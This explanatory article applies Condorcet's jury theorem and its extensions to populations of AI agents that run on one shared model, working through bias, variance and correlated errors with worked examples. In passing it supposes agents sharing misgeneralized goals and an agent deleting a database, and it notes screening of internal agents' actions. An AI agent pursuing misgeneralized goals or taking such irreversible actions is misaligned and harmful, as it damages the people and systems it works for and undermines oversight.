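# Jury theorems and error cancellation among AI agents that share one model

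## Random errors, shared errors and copies of one model

When several people judge the same question separately, their mistakes can cancel out. If some guess too high and others too low, the average can be closer to the truth than most of the guesses. Similarly, if one juror misunderstands a witness, the jurors who understood can outvote that juror. Many writers call this the wisdom of the crowd, and its mathematics goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which states when a majority is more reliable than its members. The cancellation depends on people making different mistakes, because neither averaging nor voting removes a mistake that everyone shares.

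That condition may not hold for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that acts with limited human oversight, for instance by writing and running code or by sending messages. Many current agents run on language models, and an operator who wants a hundred agents can run them all on one model. Those agents fall somewhere between a hundred judges and one judge asked a hundred times, because of what they have in common.

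### Weights and copies

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes such a model as layers of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the model processes examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. Developers repeat this over a huge body of text. They then adjust the same weights further, in a stage called post-training, so that the model follows instructions and handles particular kinds of task. The whole process, from the first example to the finished weights, is called a training run. It produces a file of weights that encode both the model's knowledge and its habitual errors.

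Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but running it once more costs very little by comparison. The weights do not change while the model is in use, so software can load them into memory once and use them for many conversations, keeping the text of each separate. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a small example in which sixteen coding agents ran at once on one modest model, Qwen3.5-2B. The software handled several agents' text in a single pass and stored its work on text it had already processed, so it rarely had to process the same text twice. An operator with more hardware can load the same weights onto more machines.

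Soni reported for Reuters in September 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the main internal platform of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. That figure covers the whole platform, so the agents may not all have run on the same set of weights.

An agent needs more than a set of weights. The operator supplies a prompt, which is the instruction or question that starts the work. As the work goes on, the model's context grows. The context is all the text the model has as input at a given moment, including the prompt, any documents, tool results and the model's own earlier output. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that comparisons of agents should cover the complete configuration, meaning the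 model together with its instructions, memory, tools, surrounding software and history of interactions. Two agents with the same weights can do quite different jobs, such as reviewing contracts and answering customers, and a casual observer might not guess that they have anything in common.

Two agents are copies if they run on the same trained weights, even if their tasks or contexts differ. Two models are differently trained if their weights come from separate training runs, with different data, methods or developers. A group of agents that are all copies of one model is a homogeneous population, and a group that runs on several differently trained models is a heterogeneous one. Some groups fall in between, because a developer can take finished weights and train them a little further for some speciality. The result is strictly a new model, though nearly all of its training is the same as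 the original's.

### Why copies still give different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. Two copies with an identical prompt can therefore draw different first tokens, and their different contexts then change the probabilities of later tokens. If one copy draws "because" early on and the other draws "although", they can reach opposite conclusions.

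Operators control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. The probability of each token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's raw score for that token and T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 69% and 31%, and at T = 2 about 55% and 45%. Temperature changes the gap between the two probabilities but not their order. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the token with the highest score.

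Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so in principle identical inputs give identical outputs. In practice, the output can also depend on the software that runs the model. In the test with coding agents in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, two engines ran the same model greedily on the same tasks, and the agents made different decisions under each. Eight agents produced 3,778 tokens under one engine and 2,104 under the other. Rounding in the arithmetic can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and that change affects everything generated after it.

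Context is the other source of variation, and probably the larger one in real use. Copies in different jobs receive different documents and different replies from tools, and even two copies given the same question may have different histories. A vote or an average can remove some of the variation in their answers.

### Sampling noise and shared bias

Sampling noise is the variation between a model's answers to the same prompt that occurs because its output is drawn at random. Shared bias is an error in the same direction that all members of a group make on a question.

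Ten thermometers with random errors hang in a room at exactly 20 degrees. They read 18, 22, 21, 17, 20, 23, 19, 22, 18 and 22, which average 20.2. Ten others all read two degrees high, so their average is 22. Individually, the thermometers in the two sets are equally accurate on average, with a mean squared error of 4. The first set is more accurate only when the readings are averaged. A person who did not know the true temperature would probably trust the second set more, because its readings all agree.

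Statisticians call the two kinds of error variance and bias. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the distinction to AI models through the standard identity *error = bias² + variance*. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick the same wrong option every time, and variance is a tendency to pick different options on different attempts. Most real cases involve both. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) writes the error of each agent on a common base model as a sum, b + ξ, in which b is the same for all agents at a given step and each agent draws ξ separately. Averaging over many agents shrinks the ξ part of the error towards zero but leaves b unchanged.

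Several recent analyses of agent groups assume that b is substantial. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) holds that agents with the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors, which can outweigh the gains from pooling. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) adds that neither more agents nor more varied prompts can remove the part of the error common to all of them. This last claim is true by definition. Rewording the prompt may well change an error that looked permanent, but that would mean the error came from the combination of weights and prompt and was not common to every copy. Only measurement can show how much error remains after the prompts are varied.

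Whether an error counts as bias also depends on what is held fixed. Textbook treatments retrain a model several times and look at how the results scatter. Hägele and colleagues point out that they instead keep one trained model and vary only its random draws and the examples in its prompt. The same error can count as bias under one procedure and as scatter under the other. Suppose one training run leaves a model with the wrong date for a treaty, and the model gives that date every time. Among copies of this model, the error is pure bias. Among ten models from ten training runs, each with different wrong dates, the error is part of the scatter, and the other nine models can outvote it. Similarly, if one factory's thermometers read two degrees high and another's read one degree low, buying from several factories helps, unless all the factories calibrated against the same faulty reference.

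This is the reasoning behind using a heterogeneous population of agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists two remedies for correlated errors that have different effects: using models from different families and giving agents different temperatures. A higher temperature adds random variation to the copies' outputs, which averaging can reduce, but it does not change the model's weights or which next token has the highest score. A model from another family has different weights, so it may also have different biases.

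### Three ways of combining agents

Whether errors cancel also depends on how the answers are combined. The simplest method is a majority vote, where each agent picks an option and the most popular one wins. The vote discards minority errors, however bad they are, so its accuracy depends on how often the agents are wrong on the same questions. Suppose nine agents answer three questions. If three agents miss each question, a different three each time, every agent gets two right and the vote gets all three right. If all nine miss the last question and get the others right, every agent still gets two right, and so does the vote. When there are more than two options, errors spread over several wrong answers also do less harm than errors concentrated on one.

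Averaging suits questions whose answer is a quantity, such as the cost of a project or the probability of an event. An overestimate cancels only against an underestimate, and one very large error can move the average a long way. If the errors are unrelated and the agents share no bias, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, so the average of a hundred estimates is about ten times as accurate as a single estimate. Adding more agents does not reduce a bias they all share.

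In the third arrangement, each agent acts alone on its own case, and the results are never combined before they take effect. Suppose that 10,000 agents each pay one invoice a day, that each is typically off by 5 euros in either direction, and that all of them also overpay by 1 euro. The random errors largely offset one another and add up to about 500 euros over the day (5 times the square root of 10,000), while the overpayments add up to 10,000 euros. The bias in the total is therefore about twenty times as large as the random error, even though it is hard to notice on a single invoice.

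Even random errors cancel only in the total. A supplier who receives too little is not helped when another receives too much. Some mistakes also have no opposite; if one agent deletes a database, other agents can't restore it by being careful. Harms of this kind add up even when the errors are unrelated, and rare events become common when agents make enough decisions. Anthropic screens the actions of its internal agents before they take effect, and according to Soni, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or more than 21,000 actions. If the agents share no bias, such incidents are scattered instead of happening all at once and for the same reason.

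### An organization whose staff are agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built two small organizations of this kind, a consultancy and a software team. Every worker is a language model with a role set by a prompt. In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns email one another until a communication director writes the client's proposal. In the software team, a project manager splits the work into tickets, and each coder must ask another coder to approve the result. Each organization runs on a single model, so the reviewer is a copy of the coder whose work it reviews. Tieman and Markou warn about such arrangements because an extra vote or reviewer adds only nominal redundancy when models have the same weaknesses.

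Larger versions are still speculative. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a Google in which copies of one AI executive replace all 30,000 middle managers, with everything "flowing from a single coherent vision". Its stated chance of being roughly right is 25%. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, describes companies with a human board and effectively no human managers. Fortune (2026) reports a similar picture from the commentator Miessler, in which people remain to hold the AI accountable for the work. Copies have an economic advantage over a mixed staff because the owner can spread the cost of one training run over thousands of workers. But a mistaken vision would also spread throughout such a firm.

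Suppose an insurer has 5,000 agents, all copies of one model, and a small human board. Some agents handle claims individually, and a panel of agents votes on suspected fraud. Others each estimate next year's losses, and the finance department, also made up of copies, averages the estimates. One claims handler misreads a blurred scan, and all the handlers misread the same policy clause. The loss estimates vary around a value that may itself be too low. The agents might also share misgeneralized goals, which matched the intended goals in training but depart from them in new situations. Which of these errors would cancel across the organization, and which would add up?

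## Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his theorem in 1785 in an essay on the probability of majority decisions. Scholars largely forgot it after his death, until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the 1950s. It concerns a group that chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct, by majority vote. The theorem makes these assumptions about the voters:

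- Every voter has the same competence p, the probability of voting for the correct option, and p is above 1/2.
- The voters are independent, so one voter's being right or wrong gives no information about whether another is.

It follows that among groups with an odd number of members, where ties cannot occur, the majority is more likely to be correct in a larger group than in a smaller one. Its probability of being correct tends to 1 as the group grows.

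The theorem's claim that larger groups do better is more credible than its claim that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the second claim is untenable for real groups, because the evidence available to everybody may fail to settle the question, and no number of voters can make up for that. The first claim is more modest and can hold even when the second fails.

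Both conclusions also assume that one option is correct regardless of what the group decides. This holds when the question is whether an invoice is a duplicate. The assumption fails if "correct" only means "chosen by a fair procedure", because then no option is correct before the group votes.

### The formula and the proof

Take three voters with p = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly more than a single voter. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the general formula for n voters, with n odd:

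P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (n + 1)/2 to h = n

Here h is the number of correct votes, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h voters are right.

To see why P(n) rises, add two voters to a group of n = 2k + 1. The newcomers can change the result only if the original vote was as close as possible. If the correct option was losing by one vote, two correct newcomers rescue it. If it was winning by one vote, two mistaken newcomers defeat it. Subtracting the probability of the second event from that of the first gives

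P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(2k + 1, k) · [p(1 − p)]ᵏ⁺¹ · (2p − 1)

The last factor determines the sign of the difference, which is positive exactly when p is above 1/2. At p = 0.6, going from three voters to five raises the majority's probability of being correct by about 0.035, to 0.683.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Let S be the share of voters who are right. Its mean is p, and because the voters are independent, its variance is p(1 − p)/n. The majority is wrong only if S falls below 1/2, which is more than p − 1/2 below its mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random variable is far from its mean, shows that this happens with probability at most p(1 − p)/[n(p − 1/2)²]. That bound goes to zero as n increases, so P(n) goes to 1.

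Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent quantities that lie between fixed limits, gives a bound that falls much faster:

probability that the majority is wrong ≤ exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²)

At p = 0.6, this bound guarantees an error rate below 1% with 231 voters. At p = 0.51 it takes about 23,000, because a margin over 1/2 that is ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many voters. The bound is loose for small groups. For 101 voters at p = 0.6, it allows an error rate of 13%, while the true rate is about 2%. The true rate is lower because an average of 60.6 voters are right, with a standard deviation of about 5, and a majority requires only 51.

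### Reversal below one half

The formula treats the correct and wrong options symmetrically. If p is 0.4, each voter picks the wrong option with probability 0.6, so everything said above about the correct option applies to the wrong one. The table gives the probability that the majority is correct. The values for p above 1/2 come from *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001), and each value for p below 1/2 is one minus the value for 1 − p.

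| Competence p | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 | nearly 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 | nearly 0 |

At p = 1/2 the majority is no better than a coin, whatever its size. Below 1/2, the best group has a single member.

Someone who knew that p was 0.4 could do the opposite of what the majority recommended and be right 98% of the time with 101 voters. But the vote count doesn't show whether p is 0.4 or 0.6, because a large group splits about 60 to 40 in both cases. A clear majority shows only that the voters lean one way, and the theorem assumes that they lean towards the truth.

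### More than two options

When a question has more than two possible answers, a voter can be right less than half the time and still do no worse than chance. List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. They still assumed that voters are independent, but replaced p > 1/2 with the weaker condition that each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then more likely to win than any other, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

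Their proof that the correct option is the most likely winner pairs up possible results. Suppose each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.40, a rival with probability 0.35 and a third option with probability 0.25. For any result in which the rival wins, swapping its vote total with the correct option's gives a result in which the correct option wins. The new result is more probable because it gives more votes to the option each voter is more likely to choose. For example, a 5–4 lead for the correct option is 0.40/0.35 ≈ 1.14 times as probable as a 5–4 lead for the rival with the same number of votes for the third option. Every win for the rival has a more probable counterpart, so the correct option wins more often than the rival.

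The condition does not determine how quickly accuracy rises with the number of voters. If each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.40 and the two wrong options with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins outright 41% of the time among 11 voters, 69% among 101 and 97% among 1,001. With four options at 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, competence is the same, but the correct option wins 87% of the time among 101 voters because its lead over the strongest rival is larger. Similarly, when competence is 0.51 and there are only two options, 51 voters choose correctly 56% of the time. If the errors divide almost evenly between two wrong options, at 0.25 and 0.24, the figure rises to 97%.

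The gain can also come very slowly as voters are added. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct option wins outright only 27% of the time among 11 voters, which is below a single voter's 34% because List and Goodin count a tie as a failure. With 1,001 voters, it still wins only 49% of the time. List and Goodin also tried rules that use each voter's full ranking of the options, such as the Borda count, which awards points by rank. In a simulated case with 51 voters and probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the Borda count picked the correct option 76% of the time and plurality 67%. The gap between the rules was usually smaller, and the choice of rule matters less than which option the voters favour.

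The reversal also occurs with more than two options, but at a different threshold. A large group of independent voters converges on whichever answer its members are individually most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong. If a wrong answer has the 0.40 probability in the three-option example and the correct one has 0.35, a thousand voters will almost always choose the wrong answer.

### Voters of unequal competence

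Copies of one model that receive the same prompt are equally competent more or less by construction, whereas people and differently trained models usually differ in competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better.

Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the expert would have done better alone. If the newcomers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time, even though both are weaker than the expert. The newcomers help when they outvote the expert's wrong answers more often than they outvote the expert's right ones. This happens when the square of each newcomer's odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceeds the expert's odds. The expert's odds are 9,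 so each newcomer needs odds above 3, or a probability of being right above 75%.

Adding a member who is more competent than the group's average can make the group less accurate. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, give the example of a group with competences of 0.5, 1 and 1, which always decides correctly because its two perfect members form a majority. Adding a fourth member with a competence of 0.9, above the group's average of 0.83, lowers its accuracy to 97.5%, because the two weaker members can now both be wrong and cause a tie, which is settled by a coin toss. A newcomer is sure to help if everyone's competence is at least 1/2 and the newcomer is more accurate than the group's majority verdict. Feld and Grofman also prove that if everyone's competence is at least 1/2, the majority verdict is at least as accurate as the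 group's members are on average.

That guarantee disappears once some members fall below 1/2. Grofman and colleagues describe a group with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28. The average is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two weak members outvote the perfect one whenever both are wrong. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that if average competence stays above 1/2 by some fixed margin, the majority's accuracy still tends to 1 as the group grows, however unevenly the competence is spread. But accuracy need not rise steadily with each added member. Without that margin, it can sink towards 1/2 as the group grows if each new member is closer to guessing than the last.

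### The best weights

A group can avoid some of this damage by giving better voters more weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked which rule is best for people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. The answer is a weighted majority vote in which a voter with competence p has the weight

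w = log[p/(1 − p)]

In *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, Berend and Sapir show where the logarithm comes from. Suppose some voters choose option A and the rest choose option B. If A is correct, the probability of this pattern is the product of p for each voter who chose A and 1 − p for each voter who chose B. If B is correct, p and 1 − p swap places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the product of the odds, p/(1 − p), of A's supporters over the same product for B's supporters. If both options were equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the group should choose the side with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a weighted vote is enough.

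Suppose the head of production is right 90% of the time and the other two heads 60%. With natural logarithms, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the head of production decides every time. If the other two are right 80% of the time, each has a weight of 1.39, and together they can overrule the head of production. The weights rise steeply near certainty, so a voter who is right 99% of the time outweighs eleven unanimous voters who are each right 60% of the time. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the group treats that person's vote as evidence for the other side.

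The formula requires knowing each voter's competence. Grofman and colleagues report a way to estimate it without knowing the right answers, by checking how often each voter agrees with the majority. They compare this to marking a true-false exam without an answer key. The method works if the majority is a good guide to the truth. If most members of a group share an error, it would rate the one who avoids that error as the least competent.

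When copies are independent and equally competent, with competence above 1/2, the best weights are all equal, so a simple majority is the best rule. Weighting votes differently can help only when the members differ in competence.

### Competence and independence as premises

Critics accept the theorem's algebra but dispute its premises. The philosopher David Estlund rejects the competence premise and considers the theorem "too shaky a basis" for a defence of democracy. List and Goodin cite a similar objection from Gerald Gaus, who sees no reason to think that people are generally more likely to be right than wrong. In the table above, increasing the competence of 1,001 voters from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the majority's chance of being right from about a quarter to about three quarters, yet few people could say with confidence whether a given group's competence is above or below 1/2.

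Competence also depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a climate panel asked whether the global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. The panel's members may be good at predicting warming, but if 2.3 is the true figure, most of them could still answer no, because the evidence fits neighbouring figures about as well. The weaker condition for plurality voting helps with questions that have many possible answers, but not when voters are more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one.

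The political philosopher John Rawls doubted the other premise, that votes could be sufficiently independent, and Henry Richardson rejects it. Every result above relies on independence, which allows probabilities to be multiplied in the binomial formula and in deriving the weights, and makes the variance shrink as voters join. If two independent voters each have a competence of 0.6, both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. If they always vote alike, both are right 60% of the time and both are wrong 40% of the time. Testing each voter separately cannot distinguish these cases, but the difference affects the group's accuracy. A majority of 101 such voters is right 98% of the time if they vote independently, but only 60% of the time if they always vote alike. Preventing voters from conferring doesn't guarantee independence, because a common cause, such as a misleading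 document they have all read, can sway many votes at once.

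## Why separate votes are still correlated

Voters who never communicate are causally independent, meaning that no vote influences another, but their votes may still not be independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires.

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers vote separately and cannot communicate, but they all read the same public figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will wrongly predict growth. The advisers may also share a mistaken theory about how the prices of certain credit derivatives move together. Even weather that gave them all headaches could make their errors coincide.

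Separate votes can be correlated because they share a common cause. Suppose two advisers rely on the same figures. An observer who learns that the first adviser was wrong has more reason to think that the figures were misleading, and so that the second adviser was wrong too, even though the first error didn't produce the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that such correlations are usually positive. The common causes it lists are shared evidence, shared ways of thinking (a common language, method or set of concepts) and shared conditions such as heat or noise.

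Language-model agents have their own common causes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, name overlapping training data, biases from the training that aligns a model with its developer's intentions, and cues in the prompt. Copies of one model share all of their training data and biases, whereas differently trained models share them to varying degrees.

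The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if several events are correlated although none of them affects the others, they have a common cause, and they become independent once that cause is held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare votes to tosses of a bent coin. The early tosses help someone predict the later ones only if that person doesn't already know how the coin is bent.

### Holding the facts fixed

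The conditional jury theorem applies this principle to voting. Let x stand for some facts about the case, such as the evidence. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Conditional independence:** for any given value of x, the voters are independent.
- **Conditional competence:** for any given value of x, every voter has the same probability of being right, and this probability is above 1/2.

The conclusions are the same as Condorcet's. The proof applies the original theorem to each value of x separately and then averages the results.

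Choosing what x should include is difficult. The most common version of the theorem holds fixed only which option is correct, which removes one source of correlation. If guilt is easier to recognize than innocence, a correct vote by one juror suggests that the defendant is guilty, and therefore that the other jurors are right as well. Once x includes the defendant's guilt or innocence, this inference adds no information. But a lying witness can still mislead the whole jury, so x has to include the witness too.

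Dietrich (2008) proposes in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that x should include every common cause of the votes, such as the evidence, any discussion before the vote, the temperature of the room, and even birdsong that puts the jurors in an optimistic mood. x leaves out private causes, which can affect only one person's vote, such as whether a juror slept well or was listening when the witness spoke. If x also included those, nothing about the votes would remain random.

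With x this rich, it is reasonable to assume conditional independence but not conditional competence. Dietrich's example is an innocent defendant who shouts in court that he is guilty, to protect the real murderer. Most jurors will then vote to convict, so each juror's competence on this case is well below 1/2. Such cases are rare, and the same jurors may be right in most trials, but the theorem requires competence above 1/2 for every value of x.

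Independence therefore needs many facts held fixed, and competence needs few. A survey chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann sets out the result for three choices of x:

| Facts held fixed | Independence | Competence above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Implausible | Plausible |
| Which option is correct | Implausible | Plausible |
| The whole case, including all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

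The premises of competence and independence do not contradict each other, and one can invent cases in which both hold. But Dietrich claims that in real decisions we almost never have good reason to accept both at once. He describes a tempting argument in which someone defends competence by pointing out that judges are right in most cases, then defends independence by considering a single case with its evidence fixed. This hides the problem because each step is sound on its own, but the two use different notions of probability.

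The same ambiguity explains an old dispute about whether discussion before a vote destroys independence. Rawls and others thought it does, while Jeremy Waldron and David Estlund thought it need not if the voters are isolated when they vote. On Dietrich's analysis, the first view is correct when the case varies and the second when the case is fixed.

An observer also can't easily check competence on a single case. The observer may see that the evidence points strongly to one option, so nearly everyone will vote for it. Competence is then close to 1 if that option is correct and close to 0 if it isn't, and the observer can't tell which without answering the question the group is voting on.

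### A theorem that allows for misleading cases

Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution keeps conditional independence, with all the common causes in x, and weakens the competence premise. Their competence-sensitive theorem allows voters to be incompetent on some cases. It assumes only that, for every ε, competence is at least as likely to be 1/2 + ε as 1/2 − ε. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as likely as one of 0.3. On any one case, all the voters still have the same competence.

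Larger groups (again with odd numbers) are then still more accurate than smaller ones, but accuracy no longer tends to 1 unless competence is above 1/2 on every case. If pₓ is a voter's competence given the facts x, the limit is

P(pₓ > 1/2) + ½ · P(pₓ = 1/2)

Condorcet's theorem applies to any one case, so a large majority is almost certainly right if competence on that case is above 1/2, almost certainly wrong if it is below 1/2, and no better than a coin toss if it is exactly 1/2. Across cases, the probability that a large majority is right is therefore close to the probability that the facts favour the truth (competence above 1/2) plus half the probability that they are neutral (competence exactly 1/2).

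The symmetry of majority voting explains why accuracy rises with group size. As a group grows, a majority of voters with competence 0.7 becomes more accurate by exactly as much as a majority of voters with competence 0.3 becomes less accurate. Since cases with competence 0.7 are at least as common as cases with competence 0.3, the gains are at least as large as the losses.

Suppose competence is 0.9 on 60% of cases, 0.5 on 20% and 0.1 on the other 20%. A single voter is right 66% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right 70% of the time, on all of the cases where competence is 0.9 and half of those where it is 0.5. Someone who knew only the 66% figure and assumed independence would expect a majority of 101 voters to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

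Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that a majority of 100,000 independent voters, each with only a 51% chance of being right, would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions. No electorate is that reliable, and they regard such predictions as a sign that something is wrong with the classical premises.

The new theorem also changes what a group should do to improve. Under the classical theorem, discussion looks unnecessary, because a large group is practically infallible without it, and perhaps harmful, because it threatens independence. Under the new theorem, whatever the voters tell one another becomes part of the facts, so the votes remain conditionally independent. Discussion that brings out better evidence also raises competence, including on cases that would otherwise have misled everyone. Adding voters can't do that, since it only brings the group closer to the limit set by the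 facts.

How much this helps depends on whether competence has the required tendency. The survey chapter defends the assumption as undemanding because it requires establishing only some inequalities, not the exact distribution of competence. But a group can be right on most cases and still violate the assumption, and copies of a model easily might.

### Copies that receive the same prompt

Nobody could list every common cause that affects a human jury, but when copies of a model answer the same question separately, the only common causes are the weights, the prompt, and the software with its settings. With these fixed, the answers differ only because the software draws each copy's tokens separately at random. These draws are private causes in Dietrich's sense.

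*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) treats the answers to any one question as independent draws from the same probability distribution. This assumption is safer for copies of a model than for people, because it describes how the software works. It fails if the copies read one another's answers before voting, or if the software uses the same sequence of random numbers for every copy, which may make them all produce the same text.

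Let pₖ be the probability that a copy answers question k correctly. The modal answer is the one the model gives most often when asked the question many times. As with any independent voters, a plurality vote converges to this answer as the number of copies N grows, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The proof compares the correct answer with one rival at a time. Count +1 for each copy that gives the correct answer, −1 for each copy that gives the rival, and 0 for any other answer. The expected value per copy, δ, is pₖ minus the rival's probability. If δ is positive, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the rival draws level or wins:

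probability that the rival does at least as well ≤ exp(−Nδ²/2)

The sum of these bounds over all rivals still shrinks to zero as N grows. If some rival is more probable than the correct answer, the correct answer almost certainly loses, by the same argument with the signs reversed. Over a set of questions, the accuracy of the vote therefore tends to the share of questions on which the most probable answer is correct.

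A large vote among copies in effect finds the answer the model is most likely to give. When the answer is a single token, greedy decoding finds it in one attempt. When the model reasons before it answers, many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the most common answer may differ from the one greedy decoding reaches. Repeated sampling is then more useful, but it still finds only the model's most likely answer.

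Suppose a test consists of yes/no questions. Each copy is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of the questions and with probability 0.2 on the other 30%. A single copy's expected score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The table shows how the score changes when more copies vote.

| Copies | Accuracy on the easier 70% | Accuracy on the harder 30% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.690 |
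| 3 | 0.972 | 0.104 | 0.712 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.058 | 0.711 |
| 11 | nearly 1 | 0.012 | 0.703 |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |

The best group has three members and is only about two percentage points more accurate than a single copy. Going from one copy to infinitely many adds 7 points on the easier questions and takes away 6 on the harder ones. Accuracy does not rise steadily with group size, because the example violates the premise of the competence-sensitive theorem. A competence of 0.2 occurs on 30% of the questions, while its mirror image, 0.8, never occurs. The limit for infinitely many copies doesn't depend on that premise, so it is still the share of questions on which each copy is more likely to be right than wrong.

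Better evidence or a better prompt can do much more than extra copies. If a third of the harder questions became as easy as the rest, the large vote's accuracy would rise to 0.80. But an improvement that leaves competence below 1/2 barely helps a large vote. Raising competence from 0.2 to 0.45 on all the harder questions would lift a single copy's accuracy to 0.765, above the large vote's, which would stay at 0.70.

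A low pₖ is less harmful when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose the harder questions are open-ended and the copies' wrong answers are spread evenly over eight possibilities, each with probability 0.1. The correct answer has probability 0.2, so it is now the most likely answer, and a large vote gets every question right. A single copy still scores 0.69.

Even when the most common answer is wrong, some copies may have found the right one. Fortuna and Bertalanič give the probability that at least one of N copies is correct as the average of 1 − (1 − pₖ)ᴺ over the questions, where pₖ is the probability that a single copy answers question k correctly. For ten copies and pₖ = 0.2, the probability is 89%. This measure means little for yes/no questions, because ten copies will usually produce both answers. It is more useful for mathematical problems, where a checker may be able to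 recognize the right solution.

Yang and colleagues built such a checker. It finds the steps where the agents' reasoning diverges and has another model compare the evidence there, largely ignoring how many agents support each side. On a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, it chose the right answer in 65% of the cases where only a minority of agents had found it, all of which majority voting gets wrong by definition. The agents ran on small models, so the figure may not hold for stronger ones.

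A common cause of error can sometimes be made to act on each copy separately. Suppose the model finds a question hard only under some wordings. Each copy is right with probability 0.9 under 70% of the possible wordings, and with probability 0.2 under the other 30%. If the operator picks one wording at random and sends it to every copy, the numbers are the same as before, and a large vote is right 70% of the time. If the operator picks a wording at random for each copy separately, the votes are independent with a competence of 0.69. A majority of eleven copies is then right 91% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more copies are added.

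A single copy is equally accurate under both procedures. The gain comes from no longer giving every copy the same unlucky wording. The gain would disappear if the question were hard under every wording, because the errors would then come from the weights, which all the copies share.

### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

The copies answer any one question independently, but their results are correlated across a set of questions. If one copy correctly answers a question picked at random from the 70/30 example, the question is probably one of the easier ones, and a second copy will be right with probability 0.84. If the first copy gets it wrong, the probability is only 0.36.

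The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two agents' being right or wrong goes together across questions. It is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For copies, it follows from the values of pₖ. Two copies are both right on question k with probability pₖ², so over all questions they are both right with a probability equal to the average of pₖ². If they were independent, this probability would be p̄², where p̄ is the average of pₖ. The difference between the two is the variance of pₖ. Dividing by the variance of one copy's result, which is p̄(1 − p̄), gives

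ρ = Var(pₖ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

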